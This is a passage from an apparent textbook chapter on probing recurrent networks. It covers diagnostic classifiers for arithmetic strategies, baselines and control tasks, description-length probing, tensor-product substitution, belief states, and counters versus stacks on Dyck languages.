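For nearly all of the GRUs and LSTMs that Hupkes tested, a classifier could tell from the hidden states whether a token was within the scope of a minus. Classifiers also predicted the number of brackets left to close with very few errors, and others could decode the scopes of a second or third minus nested within the first. This evidence comes from many networks, unlike the comparison of the two strategies.

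Hupkes took these results as confirmation that the networks use the cumulative strategy with a shortcut, a stack that they need only when a minus occurs. The results fit that hypothesis, but they also fit the ordinary stack fairly well. Apart from tokens at its edges, the scope of a minus is the stretch where the current mode or some entry on the ordinary stack is a minus. A network with an ordinary stack would therefore contain the same information, though perhaps not in a form that a linear classifier can read. The networks handle left-branching expressions easily, which favours the shortcut, but Hupkes proposed the shortcut to explain that ease, so it isn't an independent test. Training classifiers to predict the total number of open brackets would distinguish the two better, because the ordinary stack has an entry for every open bracket and the shortcut ignores those outside the scope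 of a minus.

### Finding the units that carry the scope

Hupkes and colleagues had inspected the units of the best GRU by eye. They thought the first and twelfth units might track the mode and the tenth might mark the scope of a minus, but they could not confirm either idea.

There are two ways to use a trained classifier to look for where a network stores a variable. The first is to read the classifier's weights. Hupkes did this for the scope of a minus in the best GRU and the best LSTM and found large weights on several units, which suggested that the information was distributed.

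The second is to mask the weights. For each of the 15 units, Hupkes set the trained classifier's weights for the other units to zero and measured how well it still predicted the scope. She compared the scores with those for always choosing the more common answer and always choosing the rarer one. In both networks, one unit predicted the scope almost perfectly by itself.

The two results are compatible because a large weight doesn't mean that a unit is important. A unit that only varies between −0.05 and 0.05 needs a weight of 20 to change the prediction by 1 in either direction. Two units that behave almost identically can also get large weights of opposite sign, whose contributions nearly cancel. And if several units are correlated with the scope, fitting will spread the weight over them even when one would be enough. Masking partly avoids these problems because it tests what each unit contributes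 to an actual prediction.

Masking can also miss units that encode the scope. The classifier learned its weights for all 15 units together, and Hupkes did not refit it for each unit, so a unit could encode the scope perfectly and still score badly because the cut-off between yes and no is in the wrong place. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. The test also measures only what a classifier can get from a unit. The rest of the network might ignore the unit that predicts the scope best and use others that are correlated with it.

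Hupkes wasn't sure why the other units carry the information at all. She suggested it could be left over from earlier attempts to solve the problem during training, a form of robustness, or a side effect of the network's functions being related. She later found a similarly local representation in a much larger language model.

### Decoding the gates

The GRU's gates control how much of each unit's old value survives, so they are an obvious place to look for the information that directs the computation. Following Karpathy and colleagues, Hupkes and colleagues first counted how often each gate was nearly shut or nearly open. In the journal article's version of the GRU, an open update gate keeps the old value. Most update gates sometimes came close to being fully shut or fully open, but rarely did the same gate do both. Some units acted as memory much of the time, and a few did so more often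 as expressions got longer. Several reset gates were often shut, which makes the candidate value depend only on the current token.

These counts show that units have different functions but not what those functions are. Hupkes therefore trained diagnostic classifiers on the gates of the best GRU, with five targets: whether the token is within the scope of a minus, how many brackets are left to close, the mode, whether the mode should switch at this step, and the running total.

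The classifiers predicted the scope and the number of brackets left to close much better than they predicted the mode. Hupkes sees this as support for the shortcut hypothesis, under which a network works out the mode from the scope and the number of brackets. The classifier for the running total did very badly. She had expected this because the total doesn't affect how the network should process the next token, so the gates don't need it. Since the running total is easy to decode from the hidden state, the low score suggests that a linear classifier on the gates doesn't simply pick up everything the network stores.

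The update gate gave better predictions than the reset gate for every target, though Hupkes limits this claim to the one network she examined. She also repeated the masking test for the scope of a minus. No single gate value predicted the scope well, whereas a single hidden unit had been enough. She attributes the difference to how a GRU is wired. A hidden unit can influence all the gates at the next step, so one unit is enough to make the scope available everywhere. Each gate value affects only one hidden unit, so if many hidden units have to respond to the scope, many gate values have to reflect it.

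A warning that Hupkes and colleagues gave in the journal article applies to these scores. Reading gates may require a non-linear classifier, which might then find features that the network never uses. Hupkes and colleagues attribute this risk to how the network projects its two-dimensional word vectors into a space with many more dimensions.

A high score from a flexible classifier may also be only weak evidence of what a gate does. A gate vector is $\sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, and σ is invertible, so the classifier could reconstruct much of the previous hidden state and recover nearly anything that state contains, including the running total. A linear classifier is less able to do this, but it may miss information that the gates do use. This could explain the poor scores for the mode, which depends on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. That is hard to determine with a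 weighted sum.

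## Choosing between rival hypotheses by decoding accuracy

Hupkes and colleagues chose the running total over the recursive result because its correlation was higher, at 0.95 against 0.52. Most objections to their measurements would not change that choice, because the gap is so wide. But many rival hypotheses differ by only a few points, and then the scale of the scores, the choice of test items and the baselines can change which hypothesis wins.

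### Putting two scores on one scale

The squared error of a linear classifier depends on how widely its target varies, so raw errors on two different targets are not comparable. The usual remedy is to divide by the variance of the target, which gives the explained share:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

Suppose one classifier has a mean squared error of 20 on a target with a variance of 200, and another has an error of 10 on a target with a variance of 25. Always predicting the target's average, without using the network, would give errors of 200 and 25. The first classifier therefore explains 90% of the variance in its target and the second explains 60%, even though the second has half the error.

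A correlation is also comparable across targets, but errors of scale don't lower it. If every prediction is exactly half the true value and the true values average zero, the correlation is 1 but the explained share is 0.75. This matters when researchers train a classifier on short expressions and test it on long ones, because the classifier may rank the totals correctly but underestimate them all.

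Accuracies on yes-or-no variables need a similar correction. If 90% of the tokens have the same label, a classifier with 93% accuracy makes only 30% fewer errors than one that always guesses that label. On an evenly split variable, a classifier with 80% accuracy makes 60% fewer errors than one that always guesses the same label.

### Scoring the steps where the rivals differ

Two target sequences that mostly agree will get similar scores whatever the network does. Researchers can measure the overlap before training anything by correlating the two sequences. For ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the correlation between the cumulative and recursive results is −0.08. For ( 3 - ( 1 - 5 ) ) it is 0.33, and for any fully left-branching expression it is 1.

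Because the hypotheses' predictions overlap, a classifier can also score above zero on a false hypothesis. If the hidden state contains the exact running total, and that total has a correlation of 0.6 with the recursive result over the whole test set, a linear classifier can explain at least 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the recursive result by rescaling the total. We would therefore expect a score near 36% if the recursive hypothesis were false.

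A stricter comparison removes the overlap between the recursive result and the running total. Researchers can predict the recursive result from the running total by regression, subtract the prediction, and train a classifier to predict the remainder from the hidden state. If the hidden state does not help, there is no evidence that the network stores anything recursive. Researchers should then repeat the test with the two quantities swapped.

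### What the current word gives away

Part of a target may also follow from the input alone. The recursive result is always 0 after an opening bracket, and after the first number in a bracket it is always that number. In the thirteen-token expression above, the rule "0 for an opening bracket, otherwise the number itself" gives the correct recursive result at five steps but the correct running total at only two. Decoding accuracy would therefore favour the recursive strategy even for a network that remembered only the last token.

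An input-only baseline measures how accurate the diagnostic classifier is when trained on the current token, or the last few tokens, without the hidden state. The difference between this accuracy and the accuracy from the hidden state is what the network's memory contributes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) makes such a comparison for ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read the text in both directions. Layer 0, below them, gives each word a vector that does not depend on its sentence. Classifiers identified a word's part of speech with 91.3% accuracy from layer 0 and 97.8% from the first LSTM layer. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.9% for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and from 55.8% to 75.2% for naming the relation between two phrases, so sentence context mattered much more for this last task.

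### Steps where success is guaranteed

A linear classifier will decode the answer from the hidden state at the last token in any arithmetic network that has learned its task, because the output layer computes the answer from that same state. The cumulative and recursive targets are identical at that step, so leaving it out of the score gives a cleaner comparison.

The problem is wider for a language model because its output layer takes the hidden state as input after every token, so any target that follows linearly from the network's predictions is easy to decode at every step. This is important for the experiments on hidden processes at the end of this section.

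### Untrained networks

A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each token into its hidden state, where traces of it remain for some time. A classifier can learn to use those traces. The untrained baseline measures how accurate the classifier is when the network has had no training.

Classifiers can decode parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained LSTM and trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech. Accuracy was 96.3% for the untrained LSTM, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6% for its second. With a more flexible classifier, accuracy was 97.1% for the untrained LSTM and 97.0% for ELMo's second layer. Random recurrent networks are also strong baselines for speech, which a later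 section covers.

Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that classifiers identified parts of speech almost equally well from trained and untrained networks, as Hewitt and Liang recount. The trained network did clearly better only when the classifier had much less training data. With plenty of data, a classifier can learn word by word which ones are nouns, and the untrained network preserves the identity of each word particularly well.

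Researchers also have to decide how much of the network to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, as did Voita and Titov. Comparing ELMo with these baselines therefore shows what the trained layers add to the word vectors. A network with random word vectors would be easier to beat.

### Control tasks

An untrained network tests the representation. Hewitt and Liang wanted to test the classifier as well, and for this they introduced control tasks. In a control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary receives a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, and it keeps that label wherever it occurs. If $C(v)$ is the label drawn for word $v$, the target for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

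$$y_t = C(x_t)$$

Nothing in English predicts these labels, so the classifier has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Here are their results for ELMo's first LSTM layer, in percent. A rank of 10 means the linear classifier may use only ten combinations of the input values.

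| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The flexible classifier beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points at memorising noise. Shrinking it barely lowers its accuracy, which suggests that most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off part of the classifier's input, did not make the part-of-speech classifiers with hidden layers more selective. The linear classifier also memorised much of the noise, scoring 71.2%, although linear classifiers are often presented as safe because they are simple.

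Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear classifier for parts of speech is 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity is 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that classifiers on the first layer make more use of word identity, which is easier to recover there. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

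*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to using control tasks. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best model for a control task therefore just memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for unfamiliar words, which is a rather different problem from labelling parts of speech in English.

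*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gets labels from a language model by prompting it. This method scored 74.48% on a random-label task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by selectivity, the gap between the two scores, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the language model itself may help to learn the random labels, so accuracy on them does not necessarily come from the classifier alone.

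Despite these objections, selectivity remains in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines it as above and takes a high value to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Hewitt and Liang made the more modest claim that selectivity helps build intuition about how much a classifier can do by itself.

Random labels for words are also a poor match for a hypothesis like the running total, because its value depends on all the earlier tokens. The control has to reproduce the shortcut a classifier could plausibly use for the target. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for classifiers that predict whether a hidden state, copied from a language model's chain of reasoning into another run, will lead to success. Success is more common for states from early in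 the chain, so a classifier could do well by recognising the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another keeps the real labels but shuffles them among states at the same position.

All 50 classifiers at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average margins in area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two language models. For the arithmetic networks, a comparable control might keep the cumulative rule but assign a random value to each number word. If the hidden state merely recorded which tokens had occurred, a classifier would decode that total about as well as the real one.

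### Description length

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy is the wrong quantity to compare, because it leaves out how difficult the labels were to learn. They instead measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a simple rule connects the two, the sender can transmit the rule and a few corrections, so the message is shorter than it would be without a rule.

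They measure this in two ways. The variational code includes the cost of the classifier explicitly. Instead of a single set of weights, training produces a probability distribution $\beta$ over weights, and the sender and receiver have agreed on a prior distribution $\alpha$ in advance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_t \mid h_t)}\right]$$

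The KL term measures how far the weights have moved from the prior, which is the code length needed to send the classifier. The other term is the code length needed to send the labels once the receiver has the classifier. Here $p_w(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a classifier with weights $w$ gives to the correct label.

The online code sends the labels in blocks and never sends the classifier. The first block, of $n_1$ labels from $K$ possible classes, costs $n_1 \log_2 K$ bits. Sender and receiver then both train a classifier on that block, use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they have sent all $S$ blocks. If $B_s$ is the set of labels in block $s$, and $p_{s-1}$ is the classifier trained on the blocks before it, the total length is

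$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{t \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

For example, 100 unpredictable yes-or-no labels take 100 bits to encode. If a classifier trained on them gives a probability of 0.9 to every correct label in the next 100, the second block takes about 15 bits. If the classifier has learned nothing, the second block needs another 100 bits. Representations that are easy to learn from therefore get shorter codes than harder ones, even if both reach the same accuracy in the end.

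Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, using a classifier with two hidden layers. Here are the results for the variational code, with lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Length, parts of speech | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
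| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the classifier is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels need a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten classifier settings on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two sets of labels incorrectly in eight settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. The variational method also removes units that the classifier does not need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for random labels.

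Description length also separated ELMo from its randomised version more clearly than accuracy did, though not always. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code from the second layer was longer for the trained network (56.8 thousand bits) than for the random one (54.3 thousand). The online code was shorter for the trained network, as expected, at 55 thousand bits compared with 65 thousand.

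Code length also depends on the amount of data. A representation that is easy to learn from but imperfect may give the shortest code when there are few labels, then lose to a more accurate one that is harder to learn from as labels are added. Labels that take few values, or nearly always the same value, have short codes anyway, so a comparison between rival hypotheses also has to set each code length against the length needed to send the same labels without the hidden states.

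### Building the state from the hypothesis

All these methods read a value out of the hidden state. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, instead used each hypothesis to build the vector that a network should produce, and then checked whether the network could use that vector in place of its own.

Their hypotheses come from an idea that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors, published in 1990. A sequence consists of fillers, such as digits, and each filler has a role, such as "first position". Every filler and every role has its own vector, and the tensor product $f \otimes r$ is the table of all products of a number from one with a number from the other. The representation of the sequence is the sum of these tables, so [5, 2, 4] becomes 5 ⊗ first + 2 ⊗ second + 4 ⊗ third. A linear map $M$ turns the sum into a vector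 of the right size:

$$\hat{e} = M \cdot \mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big)$$

McCoy and colleagues trained GRU networks to read up to six digits into a single vector and then write out a sequence from that vector. For each hypothesis about the roles, they fitted $f$, $r$ and $M$ so that $\hat{e}$ came as close as possible to the network's real vector. They then passed $\hat{e}$ to the part of the network that writes the output, without retraining that part. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences that the network still produces correctly.

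They compared six kinds of role: position from the left, position from the right, both positions together, the two neighbouring digits, position in a tree, and one shared role for all digits, which discards the order. Each score is an average over five networks.

| Task | From left | From right | Both | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
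| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Alternate digits from both ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

These scores are stronger evidence than decoding accuracy in one respect. A classifier can succeed even when the value it decodes takes up a tiny part of the hidden state, whereas a substitute vector has to contain everything the rest of the network needs.

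However, the comparison slightly favors the combined scheme because it has more roles. For sequences of up to six digits, there are six positions from the left but 21 combinations of left and right positions. The combined scheme can reproduce either simpler scheme by giving several roles the same vector, so in principle it can always fit at least as well. Its 1.00 on reversal is therefore little reason to prefer it to position from the right, which scores 0.99. On the alternating task, both simple schemes fail, so the combined scheme's 0.99 is real evidence that the network keeps track of both ends.

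In sorting, the order of the input does not affect the answer, and the network seems to have discarded it. All six schemes fit about equally well, so this task cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

McCoy and colleagues had the same difficulty with networks trained on English sentences. For InferSent, an LSTM-based sentence encoder, the error was 0.17 when roles were positions from the left and 0.19 when roles ignored word order. They divided each error by the error on random vectors to make encoders comparable. To distinguish the schemes, they built sentence pairs for which the hypotheses make different predictions. If roles are positions from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because "now" is the third word in both longer sentences. If roles are positions from the right, adding "now" shifts every other word and the equation fails. On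 these tests InferSent was closest to the combined scheme and furthest from the one without order.

### When the winner is also wrong

One type of network in the same study fitted none of the six schemes well, although ranking the schemes would still have put one first. This type read and wrote the digits in both directions, and it copied only 83% of sequences correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it may use roles they did not test, another kind of representation, or no systematic method at all.

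The running total in the arithmetic GRU is a milder case of this. It fits poorly on right-branching expressions, and the network smooths out its jumps. A relative score cannot reveal such misfits, so researchers also need an absolute standard. For the arithmetic networks, that standard could be the accuracy of the output layer. If the network's final answers are much more accurate than the running totals a classifier decodes partway through an expression, the network is probably doing something other than keeping that total.

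### Belief states about a hidden process

Recent work on recurrent networks has compared hypotheses about probabilities. The data come from a hidden Markov model, the kind of random process with unseen states that Dai and colleagues also used. An ideal observer who knows the process can keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After symbol $x_t$, the belief state is

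$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{t-1} T^{(x_t)}}{\eta_{t-1} T^{(x_t)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used three such processes. The simplest, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, a, b and c. With their settings, the ideal observer's belief state starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an a. A second a moves it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a b after the first a moves it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The belief state thus provides a target for every step, as the arithmetic strategies did.

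No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can describe the other two processes. The Bloch Walk has four symbols, and its shortest description uses a single quantum bit, whose state on these data is a point in a disc. The Moon process needs a more general model with three dimensions. The data and the networks are ordinary in each case, and the quantum model is only the most compact way to compute the Bloch Walk's predictions.

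Riechers and colleagues trained simple RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol. They fitted one linear map, plus a constant, from the activations of all layers to the belief states. They used the belief states of an approximation that remembers only the last three symbols as a rival, and fitted the same kind of map to untrained networks as a baseline.

The compact belief states fit better than the three-symbol approximation for all three processes. A further test on transformers and LSTMs checked whether the map preserved the angles between belief states. The explained share was 0.99 to 1.00 for the compact models, while for the approximation it was 0.50 to 0.88 on Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. On the Bloch Walk, the error for the compact model fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training, while the fit to the approximation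 stayed poor.

This is good evidence against the three-symbol hypothesis, but that hypothesis is easy to beat. Its belief state mostly identifies the last three symbols. With an alphabet of four symbols, there are 64 such sequences, and a network probably doesn't need to distinguish them all to predict well.

A more serious rival hypothesis is that the network stores only the probabilities of the next symbol. On Mess3, a linear classifier cannot distinguish this from the hypothesis that the network stores the belief state. With the printed settings, the probability that the next symbol is an a equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first hidden state, and the same holds for b and c with the other two states. Subtracting 0.114 from each probability and dividing by 0.659 therefore gives the belief state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points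 out this equivalence for Mess3.

The matrices for the Bloch Walk lead to the same problem. The probability of one symbol is 0.25 plus 0.069 times one coordinate of the point in the disc, and the probability of another symbol depends on the other coordinate in the same way. The output layer computes the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a shared constant, as weighted sums of the last layer's state. Since the probabilities only range from about 0.18 to 0.32, their logarithms are almost linear in the coordinates. A network that predicts the Bloch Walk well must therefore contain the disc in its last layer, to within a few percent. The finding is correct, but on this process it follows almost entirely from the network predicting well.

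Belief states carry information beyond next-symbol probabilities when two histories give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* bases its comparison on this difference. It gives language models long sequences from hidden Markov models and trains linear classifiers on 1,000 positions, all after the first 15,000 tokens. On 4,000 other positions, it compares the explained share with that of several controls, including a model that tracks only next-symbol probabilities. On Mess3, the activations do no better than that control, as expected.

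*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows how much a well-chosen control can weaken a decoding result. A hidden variable with eight states steered a language model's writing, and a student model learned from such text. A regression from the student's activations recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state. But a regression from a control model that had seen the eight states equally often did nearly as well. The student's regression explained about 0.08 more of the variance, which the paper attributes to the student having learned which states tend to follow which. After many tokens in one state, the text alone identifies that state, so knowing the usual order adds little.

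## Testing for counters and stacks in networks trained on nested brackets

The arithmetic networks had to match brackets and do sums at the same time. Researchers study the matching alone by training networks on strings of brackets without numbers. These networks only have to keep track of the open brackets, and there are two simple hypotheses about how they do it. A network may keep a counter, a number that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, or it may keep a stack of the open brackets.

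### What each language requires

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule. These five matter here:

- Equal runs, or $a^n b^n$: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb.
- Dyck-1: strings with one type of bracket in which every bracket has a partner, such as ( ).
- Dyck-2: the same with two types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. ( [ ] ) is in Dyck-2, but ( [ ) ] is not.
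- Shuffle-2: two Dyck-1 strings, one in round and one in square brackets, interleaved in any way that keeps the order within each. ( [ ) ] is in Shuffle-2. Shuffle-6 interleaves six strings.
- Dyck-(k, m): strings with k types of bracket and never more than m brackets open at once.

One counter is enough for equal runs, such as aaabbb, and for Dyck-1. In aaabbb the count rises and then falls, but in a Dyck-1 string it can change direction any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, call this harder case "dynamic counting". Shuffle-6 needs six counters, and Dyck-2 needs a stack.

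Dyck-2 is the usual test of nesting because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be made from some Dyck language by filtering the Dyck strings with a finite-memory machine and relabelling the symbols. Context-free languages are those that rules for nested phrases can generate. Two types of bracket are enough because they can encode any larger number of types. With four types, for example, each bracket becomes two brackets, which doubles the nesting depth.

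Here are the values that a counter and a stack would hold while processing ( [ ] ). The oldest open bracket is on the left of the stack. The last two columns show which closing brackets may come next; an opening bracket is always allowed.

| Step | Token | Depth | Open round | Open square | Stack | May close next in Dyck-2 | May close next in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | 0 | ( | ) | ) |
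| 2 | [ | 2 | 1 | 1 | ( [ | ] | ) or ] |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 1 | 0 | ( | ) | ) |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 0 | ( ( | ) | ) |
| 5 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | ( | ) | ) |
| 6 | ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty | none | none |

A counter holds the depth directly, and a stack implies it, because the depth is the number of items on the stack. A classifier that decodes the depth perfectly is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Unlike a counter, a stack also stores the type of each open bracket. The depth is 2 at both step 2 and step 4, but the next bracket to close must be square after step 2 and round after step 4.

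A network with a separate counter for each type would handle this string, because its counts are 1 and 1 at step 2 but 2 and 0 at step 4. But it would confuse ( [ with [ (, which have the same counts and need different closing brackets. The classifier must predict the type of each open bracket in order to distinguish a stack from any set of such counters, and it must predict those types in sequence. The same question arises for the mode stack in the arithmetic task, which holds plus and minus signs in order.

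### How an LSTM cell counts

An LSTM unit adds its candidate to its old value when its forget and input gates are both close to 1. If the candidate is also close to +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one, the update becomes

$$c_t \approx c_{t-1} \pm 1$$

and the unit counts the open brackets.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set by hand the weights of an LSTM with one hidden unit that determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. The gates are σ(50), which is practically 1, and the candidate is tanh(0.5), about 0.46, for an a and −0.46 for a b. After aaab the cell holds about 0.92, and a linear classifier could recover the count of 2 by dividing by 0.46.

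A GRU cannot add in this way, and its units stay between −1 and 1. It can imitate a counter by taking small steps, but to count from 0 to 1,000, those steps could average at most 0.002. Tanh also makes the steps slightly unequal, so errors build up until neighbouring counts are indistinguishable at finite precision.

In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed that LSTMs can implement counters and GRUs cannot, and they found counters in the cell states of LSTMs trained on $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$. Rodriguez had already described simple recurrent networks as learning such languages by counting in 2001, although most networks of that kind failed on strings much longer than their training data. In the same year Gers and Schmidhuber trained LSTMs that generalised to far longer strings than those in their training data.

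### LSTMs that count but fail on Dyck-2

Equal runs require only a count that rises once and then falls once. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether networks can also count when the total rises and falls many times. They trained networks with three to eight hidden units on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested them on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. At every step the network had to predict the full set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. This scoring is strict, because a network that is right at 99% of steps, with independent errors, will get only 37% of 100-symbol strings right.

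They trained each network ten times. Here are the median accuracies, in percent:

| Language | Simple RNN, short | Simple RNN, long | GRU, short | GRU, long | LSTM, short | LSTM, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 41.89 | 7.19 | 100 | 84.38 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 55.37 | 2.75 | 99.93 | 93.12 | 100 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 41.38 | 0.15 | 99.81 | 85.14 | 100 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 12.21 | 0.01 | 25.08 | 0.05 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

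The GRU behaves as we would expect of an imitation counter, counting well up to the training lengths and worse beyond them. The comparison between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 is especially clean because Suzgun and colleagues generated the Shuffle-2 strings with a Dyck-2 grammar, so the two tasks have the same kind of input and differ only in the correct predictions. On long strings, the LSTM's median was 99.35% on Shuffle-2, where two counters are enough, and 0.20% on Dyck-2, which also requires the order of the bracket types.

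Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of an eight-unit LSTM against the depth of each bracket type to see how it solved Shuffle-6. Six of the eight units each followed the depth of a different bracket type. In other networks, some units counted the length of the input. Suzgun and colleagues also found that one hidden unit is enough for Dyck-1 and two for Shuffle-2. Their method is visual inspection, like the coloured text of Karpathy and colleagues, and it works here because each count is in a single unit.

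The plots were much harder to interpret for Dyck-2. Suzgun and colleagues thought the LSTM was attempting some complex form of counting. Their plots of two strings are weak evidence for this, since a stack spread over several units could look just as complicated. A classifier trained to predict the types of the open brackets would have been a better test.

A four-unit LSTM trained to predict only the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string also learned to do so perfectly. This isn't evidence of a stack either, because two counters are enough for the task. When only one bracket is still open, only the count for its type is above zero.

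In a second 2019 paper, *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues gave recurrent networks an explicit stack. At each step, the network computes a weight for pushing and a weight for popping, and the new stack is the weighted average of the two results. This keeps the stack differentiable, so ordinary training can adjust how the network uses it. The median accuracy on long Dyck-2 strings was 100% for a simple RNN with such a stack and 1.02% for a plain LSTM. The training data therefore contained enough information to learn the task. But the plain LSTMs had a median accuracy of only 53% on their training strings after three passes through the data, so they may have needed more training.

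### Which brackets an LSTM forgets

In the earlier *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) used trained classifiers instead of plots. They generated a million Dyck-2 strings of 100 characters and trained LSTMs on half of them. The networks read the start of a string and predicted whether the next closing bracket was square or curly. An LSTM with 50 hidden units got 0.38% of these predictions wrong, and one with about 20 units got 1% wrong.

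The task thus gave away that a closing bracket was due, and only its type was in question.

They then froze the LSTM and trained a single dense layer to predict the nesting depth from the LSTM's hidden and cell states together. For the sequence { [ { } [ [ ] the targets are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3. The predictions were off by 7.04 on average for a network with 2 hidden units and by 1.34 for one with 50. The smallest networks did little more than separate depths near zero from depths near the average.

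An average error of 1.34 is large for a network that makes almost no mistakes, but the task doesn't require the network to track depth. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recent open bracket, and later the types of the brackets below it, but not the number of open brackets.

A network can even store a perfect stack from which a linear classifier cannot read the depth. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, describe a way to store a stack in a single number, which goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag. The number is a fraction in base 4, in which each ( is a digit 1, each [ is a digit 3, and the newest bracket comes first. Here are the values for all stacks with one or two brackets:

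| Stack | Base 4 | Decimal | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ( ( | 0.11 | 0.3125 | 2 |
| [ ( | 0.13 | 0.4375 | 2 |
| [ | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| ( [ | 0.31 | 0.8125 | 2 |
| [ [ | 0.33 | 0.9375 | 2 |

The newest bracket is square whenever the number is above 0.5, so an output layer can easily detect this. But as the number rises, the depth goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and then to 2 again, so no straight line fits the depth. Poor depth decoding from a network like this would therefore not be evidence against a stack.

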